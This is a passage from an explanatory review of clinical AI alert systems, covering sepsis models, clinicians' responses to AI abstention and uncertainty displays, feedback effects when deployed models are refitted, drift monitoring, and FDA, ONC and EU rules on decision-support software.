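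The accuracy figures for that comparison are also hard to reconcile. Specificity rose from 67% to 91%, yet the positive predictive value (PPV) rose only from 23% to 24%. Sepsis accounted for 3% of the hours, so a model with a specificity of 67% could not have a PPV above about 9% if the researchers had calculated both measures hour by hour.

In San Diego, COMPOSER gave 78% fewer false alarms than Epic's sepsis model in intensive care. In the emergency department, where the hospital later installed COMPOSER, the two models gave almost the same number of false alarms, although COMPOSER ranked patients better.

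### COMPOSER in use

Two emergency departments in San Diego began sending COMPOSER alerts to nurses in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. After the launch, 53% of patients received the full recommended sepsis care, compared with an expected 48%.

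After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends had predicted 11.4%, so the estimated fall was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

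Staff also identified more patients with sepsis, about 7.9 a day compared with 7.2. COMPOSER's developers identify sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If alerts led doctors to order these for milder cases, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved nobody. Patients in the two periods were about equally ill when sepsis began, which is some evidence against this explanation.

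The study compared using COMPOSER with not using it, so it cannot show whether abstention helped. *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* (Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues, 2024) cannot show this either. It surveyed doctors and nurses about alerts they had just received. Of 114 responses, 38% rated the alert useful, 39% were neutral and 23% found it not useful. Among doctors with up to five years' experience, 14% said the alert had changed what they did, compared with none of the more experienced doctors.

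Staff received a message only when a score crossed the cut-off, so a patient without an alert could have had either a low score or no score. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat patients labelled indeterminate differently from those with low scores. They suggest sorting these patients by the reason for the label, so that a patient with missing data might get more blood tests. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER in which, when a score falls in an uncertain range, a language model looks for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure, before the case reaches staff.

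### What clinicians do when the system abstains

Developers often use old records to estimate the benefit of declining to predict. They assume that clinicians who receive no prediction will decide as they would have without AI. The rule Alur and colleagues proposed for gut bleeding, which leaves decisions about one group of patients to the doctor, relies on the same assumption.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of withholding some of an AI's predictions from clinicians. In the study, 259 American clinicians read written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination of these or none, and the clinicians decided which of these conditions to treat. They worked through three cases without AI and then six with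 it. One randomly chosen group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones.

The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of those few.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
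| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the AI had found no sign of the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have concentrated on the diagnoses for which the AI gave a prediction. On a ward, misreading "defers" in this way would be dangerous because clinicians would take the lack of a prediction to mean that the patient was at low risk.

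Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference between those cases and the two AI groups. The order does not affect the comparison between the AI groups, where clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when the software withheld wrong predictions as when it showed them.

Experience with decision support tools may reduce the number of treatments clinicians miss when an AI abstains. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool, the share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. The experiment also favoured abstention because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose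 which predictions to withhold, whereas a real system would show some wrong predictions.

Declining to advise in some cases may also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had members of the public make personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. When the AI advised only sometimes, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice, while others tended to accept less.

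When the AI advised every time, the self-rated experts accepted less and less of its advice, although all of it was sound and nobody learned whether it had been right. Reasonable distrust after false alarms cannot explain this decline, but the effort of repeatedly weighing advice could. If clinicians react in the same way, a system that gives advice less often might keep the attention of senior doctors but lose that of juniors. However, the experiment concerned personal finance, so its results may not apply in hospitals. The researchers also chose at random when the AI would abstain, so they did not test the effect of abstaining when a model is unsure.

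### Showing confidence to pharmacists

A system can also give its answer and show how sure it is. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 American pharmacists to check photographs of filled medicine bottles against a reference picture. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. For the AI-assisted checks, half the pharmacists had an AI checklist showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and scoring matched. The other half had the checklist and a chart of 50 predictions from the same model. The chart showed a narrow peak when the predictions agreed and a wider spread when they did not.

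| Situation | Bottles per pharmacist | Correct with no AI | Correct with checklist | Correct with checklist and chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pill, AI accepts | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pill, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI accepts | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

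The figures without AI come from a different set of bottles, so that column gives one rate for right pills and one for wrong pills.

Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong pill. But each pharmacist saw only two bottles of this kind, which gave 30 decisions in each group. Pharmacists made 25 correct decisions with the chart and 23 without it. The evidence is stronger that the chart helped when the AI rightly rejected a pill, but the chart also made pharmacists reject more bottles that the AI had rightly accepted.

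The balance between the chart's benefits and harms changes at realistic error rates. The researchers chose examples so that the AI was right 79% of the time, but its usual accuracy is 98.5%. Suppose it has that accuracy on 10,000 bottles, 150 of which contain the wrong pill, and pharmacists respond as they did in the experiment. With the chart, they would catch about 6 more wrong bottles than with the checklist alone, but they would also reject about 490 more good ones. A pharmacy might accept 75 needless rechecks to stop one patient from getting the wrong medicine, but the chart would mainly make pharmacists more cautious about good advice.

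The same experiment gives conflicting evidence on whether uncertainty displays take time. Pharmacists with the chart decided faster in every situation, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. But Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the same pharmacists' eyes and found that those with the chart looked at the original photographs for longer. With only 15 people in each group, differences between the people could explain either result. The chart group was seven years younger on average, which might account for its speed.

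Some clinicians dislike seeing uncertainty. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses, in which nurses responded negatively to simple prediction intervals because they found them unclear and of limited clinical value. One nurse would have been more inclined to use the system for diagnosis if the range had been narrower. Developers can narrow a range honestly by improving the model or collecting more data, but narrowing it to please users would hide the uncertainty.

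### Confidence stated by language models

A language model can output its confidence in words or as a percentage, but the percentage is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was barely more accurate when its reported confidence was high. The Lahore trial avoided this problem by using three other language models to rate ChatGPT's advice.

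The usual measure of such a mismatch is the expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, intended for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, that uses a small language model to suggest diagnoses on a laptop without internet access. The paper reports an error of 0.275, or 27.5 percentage points, so a clinician should not take the model's percentages literally.

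The researchers measured diagnostic accuracy on only ten cases. If they measured calibration on equally few, much of the reported calibration error could be due to chance. For example, if a group contains a single answer given with 80% confidence, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is 32 percentage points even for a perfectly calibrated model.

Conformal prediction does not rely on a model's stated confidence. *Mind the Gap* (2025) put clinical questions to three open models several times each and used the votes for each answer to build sets of possible answers. On questions about diagnostic tests, the three models' sets contained the right answer 87%, 91% and 94% of the time (46, 48 and 50 of 53 questions) and averaged between 1.06 and 1.34 answers. That is too few questions to rank the models. All of these language models are either small or at least a year old, so the results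 do not show how well the leading models of late 2026 can estimate whether their own answers are right.

Walusimbi and colleagues use ordinary software, rather than the model's confidence, to decide when to refuse the most dangerous questions. Before the model runs, the software checks the clinician's text and refuses requests for drug doses and prescriptions. It looks for two separate signs of such a request, so that a patient's history can mention a drug without causing a refusal. It made no mistakes in a test with 21 questions. This kind of abstention is easy to test and does not change when the developers retrain the model, but it works only for dangers that they can list in advance, so it would not recognise an unfamiliar patient.

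## Checking alerts after launch, and the rules that apply

A cut-off that suits a hospital when an alert goes live can stop suiting it within months, even if the software doesn't change. Yan and colleagues list changes in patients, medical practice and administration as causes, and expect some models to stay useful for only a short time.

On the example ward, half of the 135 alarms are for patients with a predicted risk of 11% and half are for patients at 49%. If a new treatment halves every patient's risk, the scores stay the same, so 135 alarms still go off, but 20 of those patients deteriorate instead of 40. The patients with a score of 11% now have a real risk of 5.5%, well below the 10% at which a response is worthwhile. The hospital can correct this by halving the scores or doubling the cut-off to 20%.

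Changes in record-keeping can have the opposite effect. If new monitors stop sending breathing rates to the record and the software treats a missing rate as normal, scores fall and patients who need a response no longer set off an alarm. The right threshold can also change while the model stays accurate, for example if the hospital cuts its response team or finds a more effective response.

### When a successful alert looks like a bad one

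An alert that works also changes the data the hospital uses to check it. Suppose responding to an alarm prevents half of the deteriorations that would otherwise follow, and nothing else on the ward has changed. Of the 40 alerted patients who would have deteriorated, 20 now do. The model predicted an average risk of 30% for the alerted patients, but only 15% deteriorate, so it seems to overestimate their risk by a factor of two.

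A data scientist who takes this at face value will refit the model to the new records. Patients who used to score 49% will then score about 25%, and those who used to score 11% will score 5.5%. The second group falls below the 10% cut-off, so staff stop responding to them, and the deteriorations that the response was preventing start happening again.

| Per 1,000 patients | Model runs silently | Alert goes live | After refitting on live data |
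|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 135 | 135 | 68 |
| Deteriorations after an alarm | 40 | 20 | 17 |
| Deteriorations without an alarm | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| All deteriorations | 50 | 30 | 34 |
| PPV | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 49% |

When the alert goes live, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the sensitivity both fall, even though 20 fewer patients deteriorate. After the refit, the PPV rises, although four more patients deteriorate. A manager who watched only the PPV would wrongly conclude that patients did worse after the launch and better after the refit.

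A more effective response makes the problem worse. If the response prevented 80% of deteriorations, the refitted model would give the patients at 49% a score of 9.8%. No alarms would then go off, and all 50 deteriorations would occur. The next refit would use data from patients who received no response, so the alarms would start again.

The refitted scores accurately estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate if staff respond as they do now, but a nurse deciding whether to respond needs to know the risk if nobody responds.

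Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Yan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will have a test and also triggers an automatic order for it, which makes the prediction come true. Sepsis alerts carry a similar risk when the definition of sepsis depends partly on orders that an alert can prompt, as it does with COMPOSER.

### Separating success from drift

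The new treatment and the successful alert both cut the PPV from 30% to 15%, but only the treatment calls for a refit. Outcomes among patients without alarms can help show which one caused the drop. If the treatment has halved everyone's risk, about 5 of the 865 patients without an alarm will deteriorate, but the number will stay at 10 if the alert is responsible. A hospital would need several thousand patients to see the difference clearly, and the comparison fails if the treatment helps only the sickest patients.

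The most direct remedy is to withhold the alert from some patients at random and see what happens to them. If the alert works, withholding it harms some of them. To measure the risk among patients who trigger the alert to within about 5 percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold about 320 alarms. About 95 of those patients would deteriorate, and a response would have prevented about 47 of those cases.

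Withholding alarms only from patients just above the cut-off would do less harm, because a response is barely worthwhile for them. Of 320 patients at a risk of 10%, about 32 would deteriorate, and 16 of those cases would be preventable. But the hospital would learn little about patients at a risk of 49%. The regression discontinuity method used at Stanford has the same limitation, although it withholds no alarms from patients above the cut-off.

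A hospital can instead refit the model only on records from before the launch. This avoids the feedback, but the records become outdated. Or it can record each response and build a model that estimates what a patient's risk would be if staff did not respond. That model needs good data on why staff responded to some patients and not others. If nurses respond mostly to the patients who look worst, the response may seem to cause the deteriorations that follow it. Yan and colleagues regard the problem as an open research question.

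### A workable routine

Patients' risk when staff don't respond to an alert is easiest to measure before launch. In Toronto, each model first goes through a silent trial, in which it scores current patients but staff do not see the results. Yan and colleagues set the length of the trial by how common the event is and how far ahead the model predicts. On the example ward, it would take about 2,400 patients to collect 320 silent alarms. The hospital should keep these records, because they may be its last that the alert has not influenced.

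The silent trial also tests whether the live data match the data used in development. One of the Toronto projects was meant to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant. The team then realised that every transplant patient had already been on a waiting list, so doctors would have learned nothing new from a predicted transplant. The team changed the outcome to death or joining the list.

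After launch, clinicians can review cases near the cut-off, for example 20 just above it and 20 just below it every three months. They should judge each case without knowing whether an alarm went off. They can check whether the record was right, whether staff were already treating the problem, and whether an earlier visit would have helped. If earlier visits would often have helped patients just below the cut-off, the hospital has a reason to lower it. Forty cases are too few to estimate a PPV, but they may reveal faults such as a missing breathing rate.

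A ceiling on alerts protects staff from a sudden surge. If the ward usually has 135 alarms per 1,000 patients, the hospital might require someone to investigate when the rate passes 200. Raising the cut-off automatically would be risky, because the extra alarms may be true. For example, during the surge that led Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts, the remaining patients were probably sicker than usual.

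Yan and colleagues recalculate several measures every night from the previous month's data. They check for missing and impossible values, and use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare current inputs and scores with those from development. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and, on its usual scale, 1 when they do not overlap. These checks give early warning when the outcome takes months to appear.

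The divergence can be hard to interpret. If the share of patients above the ward's cut-off rose from 13.5% to 20%, nurses would get about 50% more alarms, but the divergence calculated from only the shares above and below the cut-off would be about 0.005. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend basing any adjustment on clinical importance, for example by agreeing on a minimum sensitivity or PPV.

The team also compares the model's performance across groups defined by sex, age, language and neighbourhood income. If the model does worse for one group, the team may train a separate model or choose a different cut-off for that group. Clinicians have to help decide which definition of fairness matters most, because a model often cannot satisfy them all.

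The hospital should also track what staff do after an alert, because it can't interpret the PPV otherwise. If staff ignore the alerts, the PPV is a fair measure of the model, because no one has acted to prevent the deteriorations it predicts. If staff respond and prevent 80% of deteriorations, the PPV falls to 6%, and a rule to withdraw any alert with a PPV below 10% would remove a very good alert. A better rule is to withdraw an alert if its PPV was too low in the silent trial, if staff still don't act differently after it despite attempts to fix this, or if a fair comparison finds no benefit.

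### How the FDA treats alarms and probabilities

In the United States, the form of the output can affect whether software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in detail:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
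2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Under the earlier final version, which the FDA issued in September 2022, software failed the third criterion if it gave one specific output instead of a list of options. A risk probability or score for a particular condition counted as a specific output. Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* that time-critical alarms failed too. Software that raised such an alarm or displayed a risk probability was therefore a device, while software that gave a ranked list of treatment options could avoid regulation as one.

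The FDA's reason is that people are more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list, especially when they have no time to consider alternatives. Khanna and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since students followed a single recommended drug more closely than two options with probabilities. But the 2022 guidance treated a risk of 49% and the instruction "give this drug" alike, although they are different kinds of single answer.

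The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single output. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria, it is still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives examples of what this covers.

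| What the software does | FDA's approach in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Regulates as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Does not intend to enforce |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Regulates as a device |
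| Detects sepsis from patient information and sends an alarm | Regulates as a device |

The revision also removed urgency from the third criterion, but this does not change the result for a sepsis alarm. Urgency still counts under the fourth criterion, because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

Urgency therefore matters more than format. A one-year estimate like the one in REVEAL-HF resembles the transplant example, so the FDA would probably not regulate it. Software that predicts deterioration within 24 hours is likely to remain a regulated device whether it shows staff a number, a colour or an alarm. The source of the data can also matter. Software that analyses a pattern of readings fails the first criterion, and the FDA counts hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs taken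 at separate visits.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That is a fair description for ward alarms, but the change is larger for slower predictions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size.

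The guidance is not legally binding, and practice has lagged behind it. Edelson and colleagues report that by October 2024 the FDA had cleared only two AI early warning scores, eCART and the Rothman Index. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available AI early warning score, had not been formally vetted.

### Disclosure in the United States

A separate agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the certification rules for health-record software and has revised the criteria for decision support (ONC, 2024). From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This information included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks and how well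 it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

As of early December 2026, these requirements are due to end within weeks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that a rule finalised in October 2026 eliminates the disclosures, known as model cards. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, and a few parts take effect on 1 January 2027.

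When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. A model card cannot show what the PPV will be on a hospital's own wards, and a developer's figures may be too favourable, as Epic's were for its first sepsis model. But the card can show how the developer defined the event, which mattered a great deal in that dispute. Hospitals that want this information will now have to ask for it in their contracts.

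### Interpretation and oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover accuracy and foreseeable risks. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output.

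Neither article requires an alarm to show a probability. An alarm could probably comply if staff knew what it predicted, how often it was right and what it meant when no alarm appeared. A hospital that showed a red flag without explaining these things would find it harder to argue that it complied.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers of many of these products to show that the products are safe and perform as intended.

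### Whether any rule governs the cut-off

None of these rules sets a minimum PPV, a maximum number of false alarms or a method for choosing a cut-off. The FDA's guidance covers which software counts as a device, ONC's disclosures describe a tool to its users, and the EU's articles concern whether people can understand and overrule a tool's output.

Regulators can still influence a cut-off indirectly. The maker of the Sepsis ImmunoScore submitted it to the FDA with four risk bands, and might have to justify changing them later. But when hospitals set the cut-off themselves, as Stanford and Michigan did, no regulator has to approve their reasoning, even though the choice can determine how many patients the alarm misses.

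A regulator could require each hospital to record its cut-off, the action an alert should prompt, the number of missed patients and false alarms the hospital expects, and the date of the next review. Setting a single legal cut-off for each product would be a mistake, because hospitals can need very different cut-offs for the same model, as Michigan and Emory did for Epic's.
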